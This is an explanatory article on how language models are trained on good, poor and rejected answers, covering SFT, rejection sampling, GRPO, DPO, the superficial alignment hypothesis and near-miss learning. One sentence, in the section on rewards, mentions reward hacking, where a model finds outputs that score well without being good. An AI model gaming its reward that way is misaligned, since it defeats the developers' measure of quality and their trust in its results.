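# What language models can learn from low-quality and rejected answers

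## How are language models trained on good and bad answers?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, also called post-training, they train it further on prompts and answers so that it replies to questions instead of just continuing the text.

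Many of the answers that people and models produce for training are poor. A common practice is to train on the good ones and discard the rest. Other methods keep poor answers as negative examples, labeled as wrong, worse or unwanted. What is lost by discarding poor answers depends on how each training method uses an answer, which a handful of formulas describe.

Suppose a model is asked what 12 pens cost if a pack of 3 costs £2. A good answer is "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8." A near miss is a negative example that resembles a good answer but fails in one important respect. Here, one would be "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £3 = £12," which uses the pack size in place of the price. An obvious failure would be an off-topic reply, such as a paragraph on the history of ink.

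### Probability, token by token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store, as Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, the opening slides of his course on post-training, points out. So practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

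log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + log π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, y₁ is the answer's first token and π is the model. (Researchers call a model in training a "policy", hence the Greek p.) A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each decrease of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

Suppose a model has got as far as "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £". It gives the correct next token, "2", a probability of 0.10 and the incorrect token, "3", a probability of 0.27. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.3 and −1.3. If the other tokens in each answer contribute −17.7 in total, the good answer has a log-probability of −20 and the near miss has −19. This one token makes the model nearly three times as likely to write the near miss as the good answer.

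### Training on good answers only

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given answers to given prompts. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

L_SFT = −(1/T) × log π(y|x)

The loss measures how improbable the answer's tokens are, on average, according to the model. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower it. Developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from the loss. The model still processes those tokens, and Raschka notes that it can still learn how the prompt affects the answer.

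Nothing in this formula stands for a bad answer. Raising "2" does take probability away from "3", because the total must stay at 1, but it takes some from every other token as well, and the loss has no term to record that "3" was the tempting mistake. If someone put the near miss into the training set, SFT would raise its probability just as readily. Everything therefore depends on what goes into the set. (One view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that SFT teaches mostly form in any case.)

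Developers usually collect answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by rejection sampling, which keeps only the generated answers that pass a quality or correctness test. Lambert's *Lecture 2* describes four stages: the developer picks the prompts and a scorer, generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, scores them all, and runs ordinary SFT on the selected answers. The scorer may be a program that checks the final answer or a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

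The rule for selecting answers affects which prompts appear in the training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. If the developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, every prompt supplies one training example, even the fifth, whose best answer scores only 0.6. If the developer instead keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, the third prompt supplies two examples and the fifth supplies none, which tilts the training data towards easy prompts. According to Manning's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, the method has no standard implementation and is among the most widely used and least documented in the field.

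Filtering can discard most of a model's attempts before training. For a weather-reporting system, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a filter that accepted an attempt only if it earned full credit, called the required tool and ended in a valid format. The developers then kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. Only 31.7% of attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit with the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a model with 27 billion, so the filter excluded more than two-thirds of the smaller model's attempts. The accepted attempts still included some errors, since an attempt could qualify if the model had made an error in its own code and then repaired it.

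### Rewarding right attempts and penalising wrong ones

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers starts the same way, with a batch of attempts and a program that marks them, but it uses the failures too. A right attempt earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and training raises the average reward. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split what training maximises into two parts, which for a single prompt are:

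(total probability of right answers) − (total probability of wrong answers)

The part before the minus sign works much like supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own correct attempts, and the part after it makes wrong attempts less likely. Rejection sampling is roughly this method without the second part.

In practice developers rescale the rewards. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, trained its reasoning models with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward r with the rest of its group:

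A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A is the "advantage". Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts at the pen problem reach the correct answer, £8, while 4 reach £12 and 10 go wrong in other ways, including the paragraph about ink. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. The near miss therefore gets the same advantage as the paragraph about ink. Within the near miss, the correct words "4 packs" also get the same advantage as the "3" that makes the sum wrong.

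The program that marks the answers matters as much as the formula. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data, so the developers did not need a learned reward model, whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because, over long training runs, they are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good.

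*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the penalties add by comparing the methods on mathematics problems. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks before this training, 52.3% after repeated rounds of rejection sampling, and 56.3% after GRPO. With the corrections for stale data and oversized updates that the reinforcement learning methods use, rejection sampling reached 56.1%, ahead of a plain reward-and-penalty method at 53.9%. On a smaller model, the improved rejection sampling scored 27.6% and the plain method 24.2%.

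Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's improvement over the plain method to questions on which every attempt fails. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's mean, so when all attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't affect training. The plain method trains the model on the penalties with no correct attempts to offset them, and the model gets worse. They also suggest that labeling attempts only by their final answer may be too coarse to make the wrong ones very useful. The experiments used small models from early 2025 and covered a single subject, so they don't settle how useful wrong answers are, but they give reason to doubt that adding penalties necessarily helps.

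### Learning from pairs

Plenty of prompts have no answer that a program can check. It is often still possible to say which of two answers is better, and that gives a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The older way to use such pairs was to train a reward model on them and then run reinforcement learning against its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, trains the model on the pairs themselves, with this loss averaged over all of them:

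L_DPO = −log σ(m)

m = β × { [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)] }

The chosen answer is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. Each square bracket is the change in one answer's log-probability since preference training began. The scaled margin m is the chosen answer's change minus the rejected answer's change, multiplied by β, a positive number that the developer sets. The sigmoid function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

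The formula comes from the older method, which aims to maximise reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from the reference. The best possible model for that aim multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β × [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then used Bradley–Terry, a standard model of choice in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, leaving σ(m). Minimising L_DPO makes the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible, using the model's shift in log-probability in place of the reward.

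In the pen example, β is 0.1. The good answer rises from −20 to −18, and the near miss falls from −19 to −24.

m = 0.1 × {[−18 − (−20)] − [−24 − (−19)]} = 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7

Before training, both changes are zero, so m = 0, σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. After training, σ(0.7) is about 0.668 and the loss falls to about 0.403. A single token could account for this entire drop if the probability of "2" rose from 0.10 to 0.74 and that of "3" fell from 0.27 to less than 0.002.

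Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, including this one, where the model initially favoured the mistake, because the loss measures only movement from the reference. The same margin of 0.7 could arise even if the chosen answer became less probable, provided the rejected one fell further. At β = 0.5, the same movement would give a margin of 3.5 and a loss of about 0.03, so further training could reduce the loss only slightly. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started.

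The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each update, is:

∇L_DPO = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Training steps against the gradient of the loss, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of this push. It is 0.5 at the start, falls to about 0.33 once the margin m reaches 0.7, and approaches 1 as the model moves a pair further in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

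The good pen answer and the near miss share every token up to the price, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly. The direct signal begins where the answers first differ, at the "2" and the "3". If the good answer is paired with the reply about ink instead, the two differ from the first word, and the signal puts no special weight on the price.

DPO is no longer central to the leading recipes. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* reports that open developers in 2024 typically ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, that DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage in 2025, and that several 2026 models train a set of specialists and then merge their skills into one student. Some open models, including Olmo 3 in late 2025, still used DPO. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that DPO produces a solid model but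 not the best one. But it needs no fresh answers during training, and a researcher can hold everything fixed except the pairs, so it is useful for studying what a bad answer contributes.

### Whose answers?

On-policy data comes from the model being trained, while off-policy data comes from another source. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives two meanings of "on-policy". In the strict sense, the current version of the model must have produced the answer. The looser sense, used in work on preference pairs, also includes answers from the checkpoint that the developer started with.

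Even reinforcement learning does not always train a model on answers from its current version. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch, so by the last batch the model had been updated 15 times since it wrote the answers. DPO allows a much larger difference between the model being trained and the source of the answers. Its developers describe sampling both answers from the reference model, but they also wanted to reuse public collections of pairs, which other models or people may have written. Later developers kept the answers closer to the current model by running DPO in rounds, with new answers from the latest checkpoint each time.

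This difference matters in practice for negative examples, because a wrong answer from elsewhere may be one the model would almost never give, like the paragraph about ink for a model that keeps answering £12. Sampling wrong answers from the model itself yields mistakes that it does make.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers use "fine-grained feedback" to mean quite different things. One meaning is a small, targeted difference between two answers. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, distinguish between differences a developer wants the model to learn and noisy ones, such as a change of writing style between two answers to a factual question. The good pen answer and its near miss differ only in the price and the total calculated from it, so none of their differences are noisy.

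The word can also refer to a signal attached to particular words or steps. Lambert describes a process reward model as learning from labels at the end of each reasoning step: −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and +1 for correct. In the near miss, "12 pens make 4 packs" would be labelled +1 and "4 × £3 = £12" would be labelled −1, whereas a check of the final answer would mark the whole response wrong.

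Finally, it can mean judging each aspect of quality separately. DeepSeek-AI scored correctness, format, language consistency, helpfulness and safety with different rules and models. The near miss would fail on correctness but could pass on everything else. DeepSeek-AI then added up whichever scores applied, so each update still used a single number.

Feedback can be fine in one of these ways and coarse in the others. The good pen answer and its near miss differ very little as a DPO pair, but the label applies to whole answers and records only which one is preferred overall. A teacher who marks every line of a rambling, error-filled solution gives precise feedback on each step without needing a second answer.

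## Does training only on good answers teach more than surface form?

The good answer to the pen question, "12 pens make 4 packs, and 4 × £2 = £8," shows its working, puts the currency sign before the number, stops after one sentence and uses the right price. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes all of this more probable, although the price is what separates the answer from the near miss. Hence the suspicion that SFT mostly teaches surface features, which are properties of form, such as length, layout or tone, that can change while correctness stays the same. The argument has four steps:

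1. SFT gives every token of a good answer the same weight, so the "£" counts for as much as the "2".
2. Nothing in the data marks which features made the answer good.
3. Form is regular. The "£" belongs in every answer about prices, while the right number changes with the question, so form is easier to fit.
4. A model may therefore learn form first, and from a small dataset it may learn little else.

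### The evidence of 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "superficial alignment hypothesis" to the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 examples. Most came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of an equally large model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers took these results as support for the hypothesis.

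The prompts asked for things like travel plans, recipes and parenting advice. For such requests, judges mostly look for a clear, well-informed answer, so the ratings are weak evidence about tasks where the model often makes mistakes while working out the answer.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how much ratings can overstate a model's ability. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitators also copied ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, sampled a second time, 83%. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fine-tuning lowered a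 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

The same model's score rose to 27 when Gudibande and colleagues instead trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of that type. So imitation could improve a narrow skill even in 2023. But the benchmark counts only exact matches, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in a few words.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) suggests that tuning mainly changes surface form. The paper took a chat model's answers to 1,000 requests and checked how the model's untuned version ranked each token in them. The chat model's token was the untuned version's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens whose ranks differed most were ones like "Thank", "However" and "sorry". This chat model had also gone through reinforcement learning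 from human feedback, but two pairs of models that differed only by SFT gave similar results. With three well-styled example answers and some instructions in the prompt, untuned models could match tuned ones in ratings.

Counting tokens is a crude measure of ability, however, because a single token, such as the price in the pen answer, can determine whether an answer is correct. The untuned model also predicted each token from the chat model's preceding words, so it never had to work out an answer on its own.

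### Equal weights, unequal pushes

The SFT loss weights all tokens equally, but their gradients differ in size. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p. This gradient is 0.90 for the "2" in the pen answer, which has probability 0.10, and 0.01 for an equals sign with probability 0.99. The largest gradients therefore come from tokens where the good answer differs from what the model would have written.

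Measurements on real data support this. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied SFT on reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. Even before training, around 55% of the tokens in one set had a loss below 0.1, meaning that the model gave them a probability above 90%. Among the tokens with the highest loss, the most frequent were words that introduce a new possibility or a conclusion, such as "Perhaps", "Another", "Thus" and "yields". On a sample of such words in traces from DeepSeek-R1, training cut the average loss from 3.5 to 1.5, equivalent to raising the probability from about 3% to about 22%.

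The argument's opening claim is therefore true of the loss but not of the updates. This helps SFT less than one might hope, because a surprising token isn't necessarily important. If a model rarely opens with "Great question", SFT on answers that open that way will raise the phrase's probability as strongly as it raises the probability of the right price.

### Which feature made the answer good?

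The same experiment strongly supports the claim that nothing in a good answer marks which of its features are useful. Li, Xi and colleagues had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and kept only the traces that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned four student models separately on each model's traces. All four students did better when trained on the gpt-oss-120b traces. The difference was about 5 percentage points on average across five benchmarks for three of the students, and 21 points for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B (50.5% against 29.5%).

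Both sets were correct, so correctness cannot explain the gap. The researchers traced it to how often DeepSeek-R1 switched approaches. In its traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% in the other set, and one proposal often followed another before the first had led anywhere. Models trained on its traces learned to do the same and ran into the same dead ends. SFT trains a model to copy the detours in a successful solution along with the useful steps, even where a person reading it might see that the detours contributed nothing.

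Training on good answers can even make an already tuned model worse. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that after SFT on how-to procedures, with one reference answer for each goal, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's benchmark score fell from 30.23 to 22.07 and its answers became about a quarter shorter. The benchmark accepts any valid procedure that avoids a critical failure, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce one way of writing the procedure. The reference answers contained no examples of the failures to avoid.

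Varying the style of good answers can partly keep a model from learning only surface form. If tone, length and layout vary across examples while every answer is correct, the examples share correctness rather than a style. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues instead deliberately chose diverse prompts but answers in a uniform style. That is a sensible way to teach a style, but it makes LIMA a poor test of whether SFT can teach anything else.

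### Form comes first, but ability follows

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on increasing numbers of worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, and used GPT-4o to sort the model's wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set of 7,500.

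They also trained two copies of the same starting model, one on 1,000 GSM8K solutions and the other on the 1,000 LIMA examples. The GSM8K-trained model answered 46.5% of the test problems correctly, and the LIMA-trained model 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers to these same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model 0.24% of the time. Much of the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis had come from judgements of this kind.

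How easily a model fits its training data is also a poor sign of how much it learns. In the comparison by Li, Xi and colleagues, training loss was 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek-R1 traces and about 0.6 on the gpt-oss-120b traces, but the gpt-oss-120b traces produced better student models. The DeepSeek-R1 traces had a larger share of routine tokens, such as the steps of a simple sum, which lowered their average loss.

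Learning only form can still help if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model with 1 billion parameters on eight three-line sums with nonsense totals, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained it on real GSM8K problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% when SFT used correct GSM8K solutions instead and 35.0% without SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches form and that the model discovers the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

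Eight sums with correct totals led to only 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why false arithmetic should teach layout better than true arithmetic, so chance may account for some of these differences. The division of labour also depends on the second stage. With SFT alone, putting errors into every GSM8K trace cut accuracy from 43.6% to 13.8%.

### How much information does adaptation need?

Part of the dispute comes from loose terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. With a pretrained model to hand, this becomes:

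C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest len(P) for which score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's parameters, P_θ is a program that can use the model freely, and len(P) is the program's length in bits. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or extra parameters. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

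The programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues found are short. The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. These lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist. The researchers set no threshold below which adaptation counts as superficial. They answer Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in their definition, since a few examples may bring a model to 72% even if reaching its maximum score takes far more.

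This is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for these tasks. It is weaker evidence that later training changes only form, because 545 bytes are plenty to get a model to work step by step, and working that way changes which problems it gets right. Post-training also did more than shorten the programs. With another model, SmolLM3, the researchers' best GSM8K score was 58.4% from the pretrained version and 82.8% from the post-trained one, although the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

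Both the 2023 and 2026 versions of the hypothesis are about post-training in general. Olmo 3's post-training included direct preference optimisation (DPO) as well as SFT. If post-training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the same is true of training on preference pairs, so the hypothesis alone gives a developer no reason to choose them over SFT.

Another way to look for superficial change is to see which layers of the model SFT affects. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the output of the last one is used to score possible next tokens. If SFT taught only a choice of words, training the last few layers might be enough. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the final layers do change most. But they got poor results when they trained only those layers, using LoRA, which saves compute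 by training small added matrices. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% after training in the last fifth of its layers and 19% after training in all of them. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% after training in one fifth of its layers, away from both ends of the stack, and 28% after training in all of them.

That counts against the view that SFT changes only the surface form of the output, at least for mathematics. But knowing where a model changed doesn't tell us what it learned, since it could store a formatting habit in its middle layers. The best block also differed between models, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates how well the method works.

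### Long reasoning traces transfer real ability

Since 2025, SFT on reasoning traces has produced gains too large to come from a change in tone. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples with traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. The smaller model's score on AIME 2025, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. This round of training used only SFT, and the researchers had kept AIME 2025 out of the experiments they used to design the dataset.

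Gudibande and colleagues' broad dataset consisted of conversations on every subject, in which ChatGPT mostly presented finished answers. The later traces, by contrast, concentrate on mathematics, code and science, and include the working. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for small models, SFT on the traces of a large model trained by reinforcement learning takes less compute and works better than running reinforcement learning on the small model itself. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that SFT on even a small number of such traces can beat reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

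How much a model learns from correct answers depends on where the answers come from. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on up to eight of its own correct answers per question, which is the simplest form of rejection sampling. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the training questions but by only 0.8 points on new questions, to 63.4%. They then fine-tuned the original model on correct answers from a copy that had been through reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on new questions rose to 74.2%, almost matching the copy's 74.8%. Something besides correctness in the second set of answers helped the model on new questions, and it was not greater length or more frequent use of reflective words such as "wait".

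The weak result from training on a model's own answers seems odd given that Xiong and colleagues got large gains from rejection sampling. But they used different models and repeated the process over several rounds, with fresh answers each time. Either difference could explain the contrast.

SFT may add ability, or it may only make existing ability more reliable. Kim and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the chance of being right in one attempt, from capability, which they test by checking whether any of 256 attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models over many attempts and finds that one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces solves problems that its starting model could not. Kim and colleagues confirmed the gain for a model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples. When they trained their own student using only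 questions that the starting model could sometimes solve, its accuracy improved but its capability did not. They conclude that capability grows when the teacher brings new knowledge. However, the two students were also trained on different amounts of data, which may explain some or all of the difference in capability.

Some researchers would call all of this form as well. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the structure of long traces was critical to learning, while changes to the content of single steps, including training on incorrect samples, had little effect. But that structure consists of checking, backtracking and trying another route, and a model that does these things gets more answers right, so it doesn't fit the definition of a surface feature. Even the plain working in the pen answer is useful, because writing "4 packs"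 gives the model the 4 it needs for the multiplication.

### What is worth filtering out?

If SFT copies whatever it is given, training on carefully selected answers should produce a better model. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange. A model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale than one trained on unfiltered answers. However, they filtered for style as well as quality, and another language model did the scoring. Developers still select answers heavily. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT stage built on successful reasoning traces, including some from early reinforcement learning runs. The model's developers expect this stage to teach reasoning skills as well as format.

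Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the design of such datasets. They tried many ways of verifying answers and removing poor ones, but none improved the trained model significantly. Choosing better questions and sampling several answers to each question did help. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it scored lower on the benchmarks itself. Their comparisons used about 31,600 examples and a strong teacher, so most of the answers that a filter removed may have been nearly right. The results therefore don't show that a developer could safely keep a weak model's poor answers.

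Selecting traces by something other than correctness has worked better. Li, Xi and colleagues took the DeepSeek-R1 traces, all of them correct, and removed those with the largest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Trained on the half with the smallest share of such steps, Qwen3-8B rose from 54.0% to 59.1% on AIME 2025 and by 2.2 points on average across five benchmarks. Training on the other half lowered the average by 1.2 points. Dropping the longest fifth of the traces also made the model worse, by 2.9 points, so the gain did not come from using shorter traces.

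Factual training answers may need to leave out facts that the student model cannot already recall. Gudibande and colleagues had warned that a model trained to imitate a better-informed one learns to guess. To test the idea, *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the training answers for two recent small models, keeping only claims that the untuned model could recall consistently. Of the methods compared, this one reduced factual errors the most, and it also made the models better at declining questions they could not answer. An accurate answer can therefore be a bad example for a student model that cannot recall the facts in it, because the model learns to state things confidently without learning the facts.

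### Where SFT stops at form

The claim that SFT teaches only form best fits small, general sets of conversational answers. These answers have their form in common, the model usually has the knowledge already, and people rate the results highly. The claim also fits factual answers that go well beyond what the model knows. It does not fit large sets of worked solutions in mathematics, code or science, where a model first learns the layout and then, over thousands of further examples, gets better at the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the outcome of such training still depends on the teacher, the number of traces and the mixture of data, and that a poorly controlled mixture can make a model forget earlier skills.

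The part of the argument that survives for every kind of data is that a good answer does not mark its own decisive feature.

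## What can a wrong answer tell a model that a right one cannot?

A wrong answer can show which feature makes a right answer right, provided the two are otherwise alike. Patrick Winston based a program on this idea at MIT and described it in his 1970 thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. The program learned to recognise structures made from children's blocks. It converted each scene into a network of objects and relations such as "supports" and "touches", and a teacher told it whether the scene was an example of the structure it was learning.

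*Vision and Description*, a report from the same laboratory, describes how the program learns what an arch is. The first scene is an arch, with one block lying across two upright ones. The program stores the description but cannot determine which parts are essential. In the second scene the uprights touch, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. Contact is the main difference, so the program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch. In the third scene the uprights no longer support the top block, and the teacher again says no, so "supports" becomes "must support". The fourth scene has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it. The program now allows any prism on top, because "prism" is the smallest class available to it that contains both bricks and wedges.

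Forty years later, Winston told students in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course that examples always generalise and near misses always specialise. An accepted arch widens the set of things that match the description, and a near miss narrows it. More arches could not have taught the program that contact between the uprights matters, because even if every arch it saw had a gap there, it could not tell whether the gap was a requirement or a coincidence.

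In the pen problem, too, the good answer (4 × £2 = £8) and the near miss (4 × £3 = £12) differ only in the price and the total that follows from it. A learner that compares them can conclude that the price is essential. A second right answer, such as "Four packs at £2 each cost £8," shows that the wording can vary. The paragraph about ink differs from the good answer in too many ways for a comparison to single out the price.

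A learner can draw the right lesson from even a near miss only if it describes the difference in the right terms. A learner that saw only the pen pair could conclude that every answer must contain the number 2. It has to see the 2 as the price of a pack to get a rule that works for other questions. Winston's program had built-in relations and priorities for deciding which differences mattered most, and *Vision and Description* warns that examples in the wrong order could send it irreparably off track. A language model gets its ways of describing an answer from pretraining, and no one can simply list them. The basic idea has held up in other programs. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, found that adding near-miss analysis improved a program's learning of concepts from drawings.

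### Why right examples can leave a rule too broad

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from right examples alone. He treated a language as a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows which languages are possible, receives one piece of information at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the correct language. Gold called this identification in the limit.

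Gold compared two sources of information about a language. A "text" presents only strings from the language, in any order, and includes each at least once. An "informant" also presents strings from outside the language and labels every string as in or out. According to Gold's abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces, a learner can learn the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, from an informant, but cannot learn even the much simpler regular languages from a text.

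Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of 3 and accepts every order for whole packs. It may also open packs to fill other orders, either up to some limit or for any number of pens. A learner sees only the accepted orders and has to work out the shop's rule.

Say the limit is 4, so the shop accepts 1, 2, 4 and every multiple of 3. A learner that guesses "any number" is wrong, but no accepted order will contradict it. A more cautious learner could always guess the lowest limit that fits the orders so far. But if the shop accepts any number, this learner will keep raising its guess forever.

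*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short proof that no cleverer strategy avoids the problem. In the shop example, we show the learner orders that fit a limit of 1 until it settles on that limit, then orders that fit the next limit up, and so on. If the learner settles on "any number" along the way, or gets stuck on a limit that is now too low, we stop raising the limit and it stays wrong for ever. If it does neither, the limit rises without end, so the true rule is "any number", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on it.

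Refused orders solve the problem, because once the learner knows that the shop accepts an order for 4 pens and refuses one for 5, only one limit is possible. A refused order for 1,000 pens also rules out "any number" but leaves hundreds of limits possible. The most useful refused order is one just past the limit, much like Winston's near miss.

Johnson cites Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that right examples are enough exactly when every language in the collection has a finite set of strings that does not also fit inside a smaller language in the collection. "Any number" has no such set, because any finite list of accepted orders also fits some limit.

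If the shop has filled 10,000 orders and none was for 5 pens, a learner could reasonably suspect a limit. Johnson points out that Gold's theorem covers learners that reason this way too, because it requires success on every possible sequence, including one in which the order for 5 pens doesn't appear for a very long time. Because of this requirement, he thinks the theorem has little bearing on how children learn to talk. Children hear ordinary speech, and they only need to end up with something close to the language around them.

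Similar caution applies to language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does make some use of an answer's absence from the training data, since raising the probability of the given answers lowers that of others. Gold's theorem shows that right answers can fail to rule out a mistake, but not how often this happens with the data developers use.

### Producing valid answers and covering all of them

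A language model only has to produce good new text, which is much easier than naming the rule behind its training data. In the shop example, a learner can keep naming new orders for whole packs, such as 300 or 303, without ever finding out the limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for any countable collection of languages, meaning one that could be written as a numbered list. For each such collection, some algorithm that sees only right examples will eventually produce only new, valid strings.

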